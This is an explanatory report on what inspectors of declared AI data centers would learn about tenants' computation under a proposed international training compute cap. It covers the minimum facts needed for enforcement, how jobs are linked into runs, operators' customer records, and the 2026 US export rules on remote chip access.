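# What inspectors of declared AI data centers would see of customers' computation

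## Declared data centers, their customers and their inspectors

A declared data center is a computing facility whose owner has reported its AI chips to an inspecting body and lets that body check them. The idea comes from proposals for an international agreement to cap or pause the training of the largest AI systems. Each government in such an agreement would want evidence that the others are complying, and much of that evidence would come from what the chips are doing. But companies, hospitals, universities and government departments rent those chips, often in the same building, and a good deal of what they run is confidential. An inspector who checks the chips will learn something about these customers. How much depends on which facts the agreement requires and how the inspector obtains them.

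### Training, inference and the counting of operations

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. A recent one can do around 10¹⁵ (a thousand trillion) additions and multiplications a second in the rough arithmetic that AI needs, and data centers wire thousands of them together.

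The chips work on a model, which can be treated here as a very long list of numbers called weights. In training, the chips run examples through the model, measure how far its output falls from the target, and shift each weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. Inference means using the finished model. When a user types a question, the chips run it through the weights to produce an answer, without changing them.

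Both come down to arithmetic, so one unit serves for both: the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication. For an ordinary language model a common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is close to the 10²⁵ that Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, gave for the most powerful systems of their year. Chips in real use reach perhaps 40 percent of their rated speed, and at that pace 5,000 of them would finish the job in a little over seven weeks.

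Inference takes roughly two operations per weight per token. One chip can produce a 1,000-token answer from the same model in about half a second, a tiny fraction of the computation used in training. But a service that gives a billion such answers a day would occupy nearly 6,000 chips around the clock, more than the training run did. A hall full of busy chips is therefore not evidence of training. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* includes the sample claim that certain chips are doing inference and no training, which takes substantial work to check.

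A compute cap is a rule that no training run may use more than a set number of operations. Under a cap of 10²⁵ operations, the run above would be legal, but doubling its weights would put it over the limit. Inference would stay legal at any volume, as would smaller training runs, weather forecasts and every other use of these chips. A pause on large training runs is a cap set low enough to stop work on more advanced systems. Wasil and colleagues note that an agreement could also restrict the training data or the algorithms, in which case inspectors would have to examine far more than the total number of operations.

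The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, gives three reasons to check chips, even though data and algorithms matter as much to the result. The most advanced systems require computing power, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are physical and easier to spot than a dataset. A government can also restrict access to chips more easily than to files, which anyone can copy.

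### Who is in the building

A hypothetical data center has 20,000 chips. The operator, a cloud company, runs the machines, assigns chips to customers and bills them. An AI developer rents 14,000 chips, most for training a new model and the rest for serving its current model to the public. A hospital group rents 60 to look for tumors in scans, and a university rents 900 to simulate proteins. A ministry rents 3,000 to translate and sort documents that it prefers not to describe. The operator reports that the remaining chips are idle.

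Two more parties, the chip maker and the home government, are involved from outside the site. The chip maker designed the processors and the low-level software that starts them, so an inspector who relies on what the chips report about themselves also relies on the maker. The home government signed the agreement and is accountable for what happens on its territory. In this example it is also a customer, through its ministry.

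The inspector might work for an international agency or a rival government, and might in practice be a sealed device on a rack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, is the most detailed public study of how such checks could work. It takes two terms from computer security, the "Prover", which tries to show that it has kept the rules, and the "Verifier", which checks. A Prover can be a company, or a state that makes its companies comply. The paper cites two nuclear precedents for the Verifier: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects as a third party, and the United States and the Soviet Union, which inspected each other.

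The hospital fits neither word very well. It has promised nothing to a foreign government, but such a government has an interest in checking the chips that process the hospital's scans.

It may also be unclear whether the customer, the operator or the government behind them is to blame for a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues suggest settling this through reporting duties. An operator or home government should normally notice a violation before an outside inspector does, so failing to report it would count against them. The suggestion is sensible, but it also gives every operator a reason to watch its customers more closely.

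### Four things an inspector might see

At the invented site, "access to the data center" could mean at least four different things, though people who worry about inspection often speak of it as one.

An inspector might learn the type and size of a workload, meaning the program a customer runs together with its data. For example, the inspector might learn that a workload is a training run that uses 11,000 chips for seven weeks. The inspector might see the code, which for an AI developer includes the model's design and training method. The inspector might see the data, such as training text, medical scans, users' questions and the answers they get, or the weights of a finished model, which are stored in a chip's memory like any other data. Or the inspector might find out who the customer is.

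These matter differently to different tenants. The hospital loses little if a stranger learns that somebody is using 60 chips, but a great deal if the stranger sees a scan with a patient's name on it. The university mainly wants to keep its method secret until it publishes. The AI developer's business depends on its code and weights. The ministry may not want anyone to know even that it is a tenant, and an informed reader could infer something about the scale of its work from its use of 3,000 chips. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which states fear that others will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems and companies fear that competitors will learn the insights behind their advantage.

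Size, timing and customer identity are metadata, or facts about a workload other than its content. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their computing in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) and publish summaries. An illustrative log entry covers 96,000 GPU-hours of research and development under an employee's user name, with the file names of the training script and the text collection. A reader can learn quite a lot from such metadata, including who ran the job and how big it was, without seeing any code or data.

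Someone who only walks the aisles sees almost none of this, because racks look much the same whether they are training a model or folding proteins. Wasil and colleagues list on-site inspection among their ten methods and add that, for it to detect forbidden training, the chips would probably have to keep some form of activity log, which makes who reads that log the sensitive question.

### The scheme of Baker and colleagues

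Baker and colleagues propose that anyone who owns or uses AI chips on a large scale, which they take to mean thousands of high-end chips over several months, should first declare what they own and what they ran. The declaration of use would include model weights, training and usage data, training code and some intermediate results. It would go through technology that lets a party demonstrate compliance without revealing the material itself to a foreign inspector.

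The inspector then has two things to check. The first is that the declared work took place as described and has the properties the rules require. The second is that there are no undeclared uses, either on the chips of known data centers or at hidden sites. A violator would target whichever check is easiest to evade, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest check.

At the invented site, the developer might declare a run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The inspector would confirm that this run produced the model and that the total is under the cap. The inspector also has to know that the site's other chips were not secretly used for training, which means checking other tenants. The ministry's 3,000 chips are too many to ignore, but the hospital's 60 are few enough to leave out. Baker and colleagues think their neglect of small-scale computing may be a virtue, since it limits the room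 for government overreach. They also argue that accounting for chips is less intrusive than accounting for something like electricity, which people use for many other purposes.

To carry out the checks they describe six "layers", each of which could in principle do the entire job without the others:

1. Security features inside the AI chips would make the chips keep records of what they ran, for confidential analysis.
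2. Network taps, which are separate devices on the connections between chips, would sample the traffic and compare it with the declared work.
3. Analog sensors such as power meters would show how much computing took place, while trusted computers reran pieces of the declared work to see whether the results matched.
4. Whistleblower programs would give staff a protected, non-public way to report violations.
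5. Interviews with staff might bring out inconsistencies in the official account.
6. National intelligence agencies would collect evidence by their usual means, human sources and intercepted communications among them.

The last three need little new technology and could start soonest, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The first three could provide firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until research makes substantial progress. Their study draws on published literature and 18 expert interviews, with no trial at a working data center, so it is best read as a description of what engineers would have to build.

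The same researchers warn that verification without restraint could "compromise sensitive information, hinder innovation, and centralize information and power." A network tap or sensor, for example, could contain a hidden function for espionage or sabotage, so they want both sides to vet the designs and the inspected side to limit what the devices can send out. They would also require several parties to approve any enforcement action that the hardware can carry out, such as blocking a workload. Wasil and colleagues worry that states may reject on-site inspection as an intrusion on privacy and sovereignty. Arms control has long involved a trade-off between assurance and exposing secrets, but many of the secrets at a data center belong to tenants who never joined the agreement.

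### Where things stand in late 2026

As of late November 2026 no such inspection regime exists, and there is no international compute cap for one to enforce. Proposals are plentiful.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the number of operations used in training, track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026) recommends, but does not predict, "Plan A", a scenario in which the two countries delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending the plan against critics who see it as a "global panopticon", lists its rules for data centers. All data centers that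 host AI chips would register and submit to inspections. Those that train AI would also enter basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database, and it would have to be possible to prove that they run the code they claim to run. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* relies more on human inspectors, who would work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centers, question them and examine the hardware by hand.

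Dean and Larsen's November 17 proposal starts from the companies' own logs. They concede that the basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat, and they estimate that further auditing could reduce the error to about 6 percent.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) concludes that checking rules on data-center AI could become possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One of its designs requires purpose-built verification hardware in the data centers. Harack thinks oversight of ordinary commercial models could begin with existing technology, but he would not trust that technology to protect state secrets from a capable adversary.

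Political progress is further behind. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likened Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set self-interest aside, and little has happened since July to refute the comparison. In September President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, but nothing in it legally compels any of them to change their behavior, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global AI rules while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. But they agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, according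 to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described that agreement, did not mention inspections.

According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), even the more modest plan for the two governments to notify each other of serious AI incidents was not yet in operation in mid-November. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to their own government, and they expect binding, verifiable agreements between the two countries to take a long time.

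The closest thing to a disclosure duty for data centers is a US export control rule. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the rule on November 16 and that it took effect immediately. It requires overseas data centers serving companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries to identify their end users. The rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from renting American chips abroad that they are not allowed to buy, and it does not limit the size of training runs.

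## The minimum facts needed to enforce a compute cap

A compute cap limits how much arithmetic chips do for one training run, whoever the customer is, whereas the American export rule of November 16 depends on who rents the chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early technical design for checking rules on AI training, looks for the smallest set of actions that an inspector could require of a developer and still be likely to detect a violation. One can choose the minimum facts in the same way, by starting from the wording of the rule and keeping only those an inspector needs to apply it.

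### From the rule to the list

The rule is that no training run may use more than T operations. Chips cannot work faster than their peak speed, so for any group of them

operations done ≤ number of chips × seconds available × peak operations per second per chip

To fill in the right-hand side, an inspector needs to know the chips, the time and the peak speed. The words "training" and "run" in the rule raise two further questions. That gives five facts:

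1. the number and type of chips
2. the time for which they were available
3. the number format in which they calculated, which sets their peak speed
4. whether the work was training
5. which jobs belong to the same run

An inspector who lacks one of these facts must either take the operator's word or assume a violation, and that assumption puts innocent customers under suspicion.

Inspectors need to know the type of chips as well as the number, because chips differ widely in computing power. Baker and colleagues note that 100 high-end gaming processors have about the computing power of 33 H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia data center chip that researchers often use as a unit). An inspector who knew only the number could misjudge a data center's computing power by a factor of three, even if everyone had followed the rules.

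An inspector needs to know how long the chips have been available, because a visit shows only what is there that day. A group of 5,000 chips that arrived last week looks the same as one that has been running since January, but the older group could have done dozens of times as much work. The chips may have been available for longer than the operator says they were busy, and the inspector would need to check any claim that they stood idle.

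The number format also matters, though less obviously, because chips calculate faster when they store each number with fewer binary digits. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Published estimates use both speeds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives around one week for 16 H100s to do 10²² operations, or about 10¹⁵ a second for each chip, while a cost estimate by Baker and colleagues uses 1.98 × 10¹⁵. The label on a chip shows its type, but the format depends on the customer's software, so to learn it the inspector needs information about the program as well as the building. The inspector can avoid asking by always assuming the fastest format the chip supports. This still enforces the limit, but fewer customers' estimated totals fall safely below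 it.

Without the fourth fact, the inspector would mistake a busy chatbot for a violation. Training and inference both send data through the model, which engineers call a forward pass, but training adds a backward pass to work out how to change the weights. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference. Even so, the chatbot service in the earlier example, which gives a billion answers a day, does about 2 × 10²³ operations daily and reaches 10²⁵ every 50 days without training anything.

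The fifth fact is needed because the cap applies to a whole run, which can consist of many jobs. If the inspector compared each job with the cap separately, a run that exceeded the cap would pass as long as each of its jobs was under it.

The list does not include the content of the model, the training data or the source code. The total compute depends on the number of tokens, not their content, so it is the same whether the text is medical research or malware. Shavit points out that training for a good purpose and training for a criminal one use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. This is a serious obstacle to banning harmful models, but not to enforcing a cap, which treats both alike, so the inspector does not need to tell them apart. Source code would help to show whether a job was training, which is the fourth fact on the list, but other evidence may show this too.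 An inspector who calculates the total from the number of chips and how long they ran does not even need the number of weights and tokens.

### How far a count of chips goes

If the cap T is 10²⁵ operations and each chip does 10¹⁵ operations a second, a forbidden run needs more than 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 2.8 million chip-hours. That would take a thousand chips at least 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, and a hundred thousand chips at least 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours.

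These are the shortest possible times. At a more realistic 40 percent of peak speed, the thousand chips would take 289 days and the hundred thousand nearly three days. Baker and colleagues report that chips achieve from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of peak speed, depending on the workload, the hardware and the quality of the engineering, so a better estimate requires knowing more about the customer's work. An inspector who wants to rely on a count alone has to use the peak, which leads to false alarms but not to missed violations.

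For the invented data center with 20,000 chips, the same calculation gives the following times to reach 10²⁵ operations.

| Who has the chips | Chips | At 10¹⁵ operations a second | At 2 × 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | 60 | 5.3 years | 2.6 years |
| University | 900 | 129 days | 64 days |
| Nobody (reported idle) | 2,040 | 57 days | 28 days |
| Ministry | 3,000 | 39 days | 19 days |
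| AI developer | 14,000 | 8 days | 4 days |

Suppose an inspector comes every 90 days and considers each tenant alone. The inspector can clear the hospital from the count at either speed, without knowing that it is a hospital. The count is enough to clear the university only at the slower speed, so the university's privacy depends on a detail of its arithmetic. The count is not enough to clear the ministry or the developer, and the inspector can clear unused chips only if someone shows that they were idle.

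*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a similar first step. Inspectors would rule out facilities whose number and type of chips make them incapable of a large training run, and confirm this with physical inspections. They would immediately exclude chips of the wrong type, such as most ordinary processors. Only the operators of the remaining sites would have to show what their chips had been doing.

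The number of remaining sites depends on the cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a ban on training above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring from 10²². The hospital's 60 chips could reach the lower threshold in under two days, so counting them would no longer be enough to clear the hospital. Thresholds may also have to fall over time.

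For a large site, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the operator adds up all the chip-time and shows that inspectors have already verified enough of it as other work to leave too little for a violation. At the invented site, 20,000 chips could do at most 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, and a run of 10²⁵ would take about a fifth of that. If inspectors can account for 81 percent of the chip-time, the rest is too small to hold a forbidden run from start to finish. That margin is quite generous for one month, but unexplained time accumulates, so it must stay below 6.4 percent of the total over 90 days and below 1.6 percent over a year.

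An honest operator's declared total may also differ from the number of operations its chips performed. During training, chips often repeat a calculation because that is quicker than storing the result and fetching it again. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. Under a cap of 10²⁵, this run is exactly at the limit if the rule counts only the operations that the training method strictly requires, but 50 percent over if it counts everything the chips did. The agreement would have to specify which count applies. If it uses the narrower one, inspectors will need some way to account for the other 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which equal half the cap.

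### Linking jobs into runs

Training software regularly saves its progress so that a fault doesn't destroy weeks of work. The saved file, called a checkpoint, contains the model's current weights and some bookkeeping data. Chips in another building, rented under another customer's account, can load the checkpoint and continue training. Five consecutive rentals of 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, each a quarter of the cap, can therefore add up to a single training run of 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the cap.

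A customer could also combine rentals at several data centers at the same time. Scher and Thiergart consider 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each. Each would need at least 23 days to perform 10²⁵ operations alone, but all 20 working on one model could do it in 28 hours, the same as a single site with 100,000 chips. In practice they would be slower, because distant sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model. But Scher and Thiergart think a state determined to break an agreement could accept a cost increase of, say, 30 percent, and they expect distributed training methods to improve. They doubt that inspectors could safely ignore sites with even a few hundred or a few thousand chips.

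This weakens the clearances in the table above. The university's 900 chips cannot produce a forbidden run in 100 days, but they could contribute to one. A large site also has a smaller margin for unexplained time. If the developer has declared a legal run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations, another 10²⁴, about 2 percent of what the site can do in a month, would bring it to the cap. The inspector therefore has to know that nobody continued the run after its declared end.

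*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) finds it fairly straightforward for one cloud company to recognize a training run spread across its own data centers, since it can see all of them. When a run is split among several companies, each sees only part of it. To connect the parts, the companies would have to exchange information about their customers' training runs, which is commercially sensitive and could raise antitrust problems, so the paper calls for a technical system that lets them compare records without exposing them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* notes that linking the parts only works if every host can reliably recognize training on its own machines. A host that mistakes part of a training run for something else won't submit it for comparison, so an error about the fourth fact also causes an error about the fifth.

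Linking two jobs can take very little information. They belong to the same run if one began with the weights that the other produced. A short fingerprint of the weights file, recorded at the end of each job and the start of the next, could establish this without revealing the weights, provided the fingerprint is genuine. Shavit would have the chips save occasional snapshots of the weights, which could serve a similar purpose. Know-your-customer checks, in which the operator verifies who is renting, are a rougher substitute because one customer can have many unrelated runs and several customers can share a run. These checks also reveal the name that the ministry wants to keep to itself, which a fingerprint need not do.

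Inspectors would still need a definition of a run, and the proposals differ. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) counts the operations used to train a model and any earlier models it was derived from. If a company fine-tunes a finished model (trains it a little further for some task), the total includes the original model's training. If it trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation), the total includes the larger model's training. Under this definition, a few hours of work on 60 chips could break the cap if the original model was already above it.

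*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* faces the same problem, since by its count 50 to 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and many of them are free to download. It sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of models that predate the agreement. This is more practical for small users, but inspectors would still have to know which model a job started from. They could compare fingerprints to identify a published model, but for a secret one they would need a reliable record of its training history, so the required facts would include some from before the inspections began.

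### Four rules and what each requires

The table compares a cap on each training run with three other possible rules. A cap on all computation limits how much one owner's chips may compute for any purpose, a pause bans training at any scale, and a content rule bans certain data, methods or capabilities.

| Rule | Chips and time | Number format | Whether it is training | Links between jobs | Data, code or model |
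|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on all computation | Yes, and who controls the chips | Yes, or assume the fastest | No | No | No |
| Cap on each training run | Yes | Yes, or assume the fastest | Yes | Yes, back to the starting model | No |
| Full training pause, inference allowed | Yes, so that no chip-time escapes notice | No | Yes, for every job | No | No |
| Content rule | Yes, to find every run it covers | Only if it applies above a certain size | Yes, if it concerns training | Yes, if a run's history matters | Yes |

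The cap on all computation is the easiest to inspect. Baker and colleagues describe the simplest version, a limit on how much computing power anyone may own. Inspectors check the declared chips and look for undeclared ones, but don't ask how the chips are used. The example rule in *Keep the Future Human* combines a cap of 10²⁷ operations on training with a cap of 10²⁰ operations a second on running a model. Reaching the second cap would take 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, so an owner with fewer of these chips complies with it automatically. A limit on all computation protects customers' secrets, but it also restricts customers who pose no danger, such as those analyzing tumor scans or forecasting the weather.

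Under a full pause on training, inspectors would not need to know how large a run was or which jobs belonged to it. But they would have to classify every job correctly, however small, because the hospital's 60 chips are plenty for training a modest model. Governments would probably exempt small jobs to avoid this work. The pause would then become a low cap, and inspectors would again need to know which jobs belonged to the same run.

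Inspectors can sometimes tell from the wiring whether a job was training. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can easily carry text, but not the updates that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors would check cables and network equipment without needing to see any code. By the ceiling calculation, 128 chips on their own need about two and a half years at peak speed to reach 10²⁵ operations, so the wiring is strong evidence of compliance with a cap. It is weak evidence of compliance with a full pause, because a group of 128 chips can train many smaller models. The arrangement could also obstruct services that handle images or video, and better methods of distributed training may make it less effective.

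To enforce content rules, someone, or a program that both sides trust, has to examine the data, the code or the model itself. Shavit's examples include whether the training text contains code for cyberattacks, what share of the training steps used a particular method, and how well the finished model does on certain tests. A rule can also combine these, for instance by limiting a model's test results if its developer used more than a set amount of computation to train it on writing code. Baker and colleagues add limits on military models, which might restrict weapons data. Scher and Thiergart think outside measurements such as power use are unlikely to help with rules about data or a model's design.

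### Reinforcement learning

The table depends on being able to tell training from inference, which reinforcement learning makes difficult. Reinforcement learning is a standard way of improving models at mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable results. The model generates attempts at a problem. A program or another model then scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. The improved model generates new attempts, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times.

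Generating an attempt is inference. For a model with 100 billion weights, generating an attempt of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, and learning from it takes about 6 × 10¹⁴. If the developer learns from every attempt, generation makes up a quarter of the arithmetic. If the developer generates ten attempts and learns only from the best, generation makes up more than three quarters, and a run with 10²⁵ operations of training in the strict sense would take about 4.3 × 10²⁵ in total.

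Which of these figures counts toward a training cap matters a great deal. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that machine-generated data is cheaper than data written by people but takes a lot of computation to produce, whereas human writing takes none. A cap that leaves out this computation lets a developer put far more into a model than the stated limit. *Keep the Future Human* would count it, but then the inspector must connect the training job to generation jobs that may have run elsewhere, weeks earlier, and that looked like an ordinary chatbot service. Matching weights can no longer establish that connection, so the inspector has to find out where a model's outputs went.

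Whether a model's outputs are used to train another model is awkward to check. A developer may use the same model, on the same chips, to answer the public's questions and to produce practice problems for its successor, and the two uses differ in what happens to the text afterwards. An inspector could perhaps track the files by fingerprint without reading them, but the outputs include users' conversations, so this check would come closer to users' private data than any other on the list.

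The pause has the same difficulty. If generation counts as training, an inference service is legal only as long as nobody trains on its output. If it does not, developers can stockpile solved problems during the pause and use them when it ends. Baker and colleagues consider the distinction between training and inference too coarse for most of the rules they study, partly because generated data may account for a growing share of the computation behind new models. The distinction is still useful for finding chips that are plainly doing something else, but it seems a poor basis for a rule about advanced AI in 2026 unless the agreement defines training in some detail.

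### Narrow rules and narrow inspection

Supporters of a compute cap can argue that if the rule limits only quantity, inspectors need to know only quantities. This is nearly right for the five facts. None of them includes any training text or code, and the first three are enough for a small site.

A rule that forbids only a narrow set of activities tends to require inspectors to know more about customers' work. A ban on training models to write cyberattack code would leave almost every customer free to work as before, but inspectors would have to examine training data to enforce it. They could enforce a cap on all computation with little more than an inventory, but the cap could stop thousands of harmless projects. Baker and colleagues would like rules to target harmful development as precisely as possible, with cautious thresholds where precision isn't achievable. An imprecise threshold is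 often better for customers' confidentiality.

The argument also leaves out the evidence an inspector would need to believe a fact. The ministry may be willing to make a short statement such as "These 3,000 chips did no training," but a foreign inspector has little reason to believe it. The inspector could check by rerunning part of the work and comparing the results, but Scher and Thiergart call the need for access to code a major downside of this method, even when the access is meant to be secure. They add that code and weights might one day be as sensitive for a government as the location of its nuclear weapons. They also observe that access can substitute for technology, so an inspector can read the code when no instrument can prove the statement by itself. An agreement made in a hurry, before such instruments exist, could therefore require much more intrusive inspections than the same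 agreement made a few years later.

Existing law mostly avoids the problem by trusting the companies. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the Act, like American and British policy, relied on figures that developers reported themselves and had no independent technical means of checking them. Cloud companies' billing records already contain chip type and chip-hours, which would cover much of the first two facts for rented chips.

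The instrument closest to the wording of the rule would be a tamper-resistant counter on each chip that reported only how many operations the chip had done. Ansari lists this among the mechanisms that still need research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years before enough chips have it. Even then, the counters would give the inspector a total for the ministry's 3,000 chips without showing whether they had spent the month training a model or translating documents.

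## Customer identity and the records operators already hold

Data center operators already bill customers by the chip-hour and know a good deal else about them, and a government can often demand some of this information from the operator. Inspection would add to what the operator and the government know.

### What the landlord can see

At the invented data center, the operator's file on the university might hold its name and address, the name of the person who signed the contract, and the account that pays. It would also show that the university rented 900 chips of a certain type from March to May. Monitoring software would add how busy the chips were, how much data went in and out, and which internet addresses it came from. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that operators often collect such data for billing, marketing, service analysis, optimization and legal duties. The paper argues that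 operators could probably use it to estimate how much computation a job used and to tell large-scale training from inference.

The paper calls this information non-confidential, which is fair as long as only the operator and the customer have it. The university has to let the operator count the chips, but it has not agreed to let a foreign inspector see the count.

Operators' customer records usually contain less about ownership than about anything else. An operator needs to know that it will be paid, and a company can pay its bills without disclosing its owners. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), a regulation from the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, required banks to identify and verify the beneficial owners of company customers, meaning the people who ultimately own or control those companies. American cloud operators have no general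 duty of this kind.

For code, data and weights, what an operator is able to see differs from what it is allowed to see. While an ordinary job runs, the machines' memory holds the weights and data in readable form. An administrator with enough access could copy them, but contracts, data protection law and the operator's own controls forbid it. Some laws make an exception by requiring operators to detect and report images of child sexual abuse. Confidential computing, discussed later, replaces some of these rules with a technical barrier. The operator also sees less when a customer rents bare machines and brings its own software than when it uses the operator's ready-made training tools.

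The operator's records cover quantities fairly well but include almost nothing about content. An operator can check compliance with a compute cap without direct access to the customer's code and data. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, it currently needs that access to verify what kind of data a customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

A bill is fairly good evidence of the hours used, because the operator wants to charge for every hour and the customer will dispute any hour it did not use. When the operator is its own customer, as several of the largest AI developers are, there is no separate customer to dispute the figures. *Governing Through the Cloud* would count such internal use like any other, so that no company escapes the rules by classifying its training as in-house. For that use, an inspector would be relying on the company's own figures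 about itself.

### The American register that never started

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require operators to check who their largest customers are. Operators would keep records on customers above a threshold of computing power and report those that posed a high risk. The threshold could change over time so that it would apply only to the most advanced developers.

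Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government. It also told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. Executive Order 13984, of January 2021, had already called for rules on identifying foreign account holders. The Department of Commerce (2024) combined the cloud requirements of both orders in a proposed rule. Cloud companies would have had to collect a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses, and to identify the owners behind a company account. *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule* (Rapa and Evans, 2024) explained that the duties extended to foreign resellers of American cloud services. The rule would have covered small hosting firms as well as large ones.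 *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (i2Coalition, 2024) ran to about 40 pages and came from a trade body whose members are mostly small and medium-sized businesses.

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting duties. The revocation did not affect the older order, but the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* seems never to have been finalized. The AGORA database of AI laws still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. *Governing Through the Cloud* had recommended extending the checks to domestic customers at the frontier of AI, but that did not happen either.

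### Customer names as a condition of buying chips

The US government has since addressed customer identity again, this time through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, made two rules in 2026.

The first covers sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, an exporter who wants a case-by-case review has to give the US government a list of the customers who will rent the chips remotely, if they or their ultimate parent companies are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. The exporter must also describe how the data center checks its customers, and verify that nobody will pass on weights trained on the chips to users not named in the application. A Chinese data center that wants these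 chips therefore has to let a rival government see much of its customer list as a condition of the sale, though no arms control agreement requires it.

The second rule covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. These rentals had appeared legal, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), but BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited them. BIS (2026) announced the new rule in mid-November, and it took effect on November 19, when the government published it in the Federal Register. Anyone who supplies covered chips needs a license if they know that a data center will provide more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

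A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so an H100 scores about 16,000 with either 16-bit numbers (1,000 × 16) or 8-bit numbers (2,000 × 8). Dividing the threshold of 12 million by 16,000 gives 750 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that TechCrunch calculated the same figure. The threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, whereas a cap limits the total for a run. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, 750 chips would take 154 days to reach 10²⁵ operations.

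Ownership checks require more information about customers than billing does. Suppliers have to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, including whether restricted companies indirectly own or control any of them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The checks still apply when a customer rents through an intermediary, and separate sites count together if they share work as a single system. The rule also covers the companies for which a direct customer trains models, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A software firm in Singapore that rents a thousand chips may now have to tell the operator it rents from who its own clients are.

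The license requirement affects only companies with a parent in a restricted country, but a data center has to ask every customer to find out which those are. Katten reads the rule to mean that a supplier who gets no answer is presumed to know of a forbidden use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a refusal more mildly, as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve. Under either reading, a refusal puts the sale at risk, so most data centers will probably ask.

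Under one exemption, data centers need no license for computing that serves only a commercial recommender system, such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products. To use the exemption, somebody has to establish that the customer's chips run nothing else, which ownership records cannot show.

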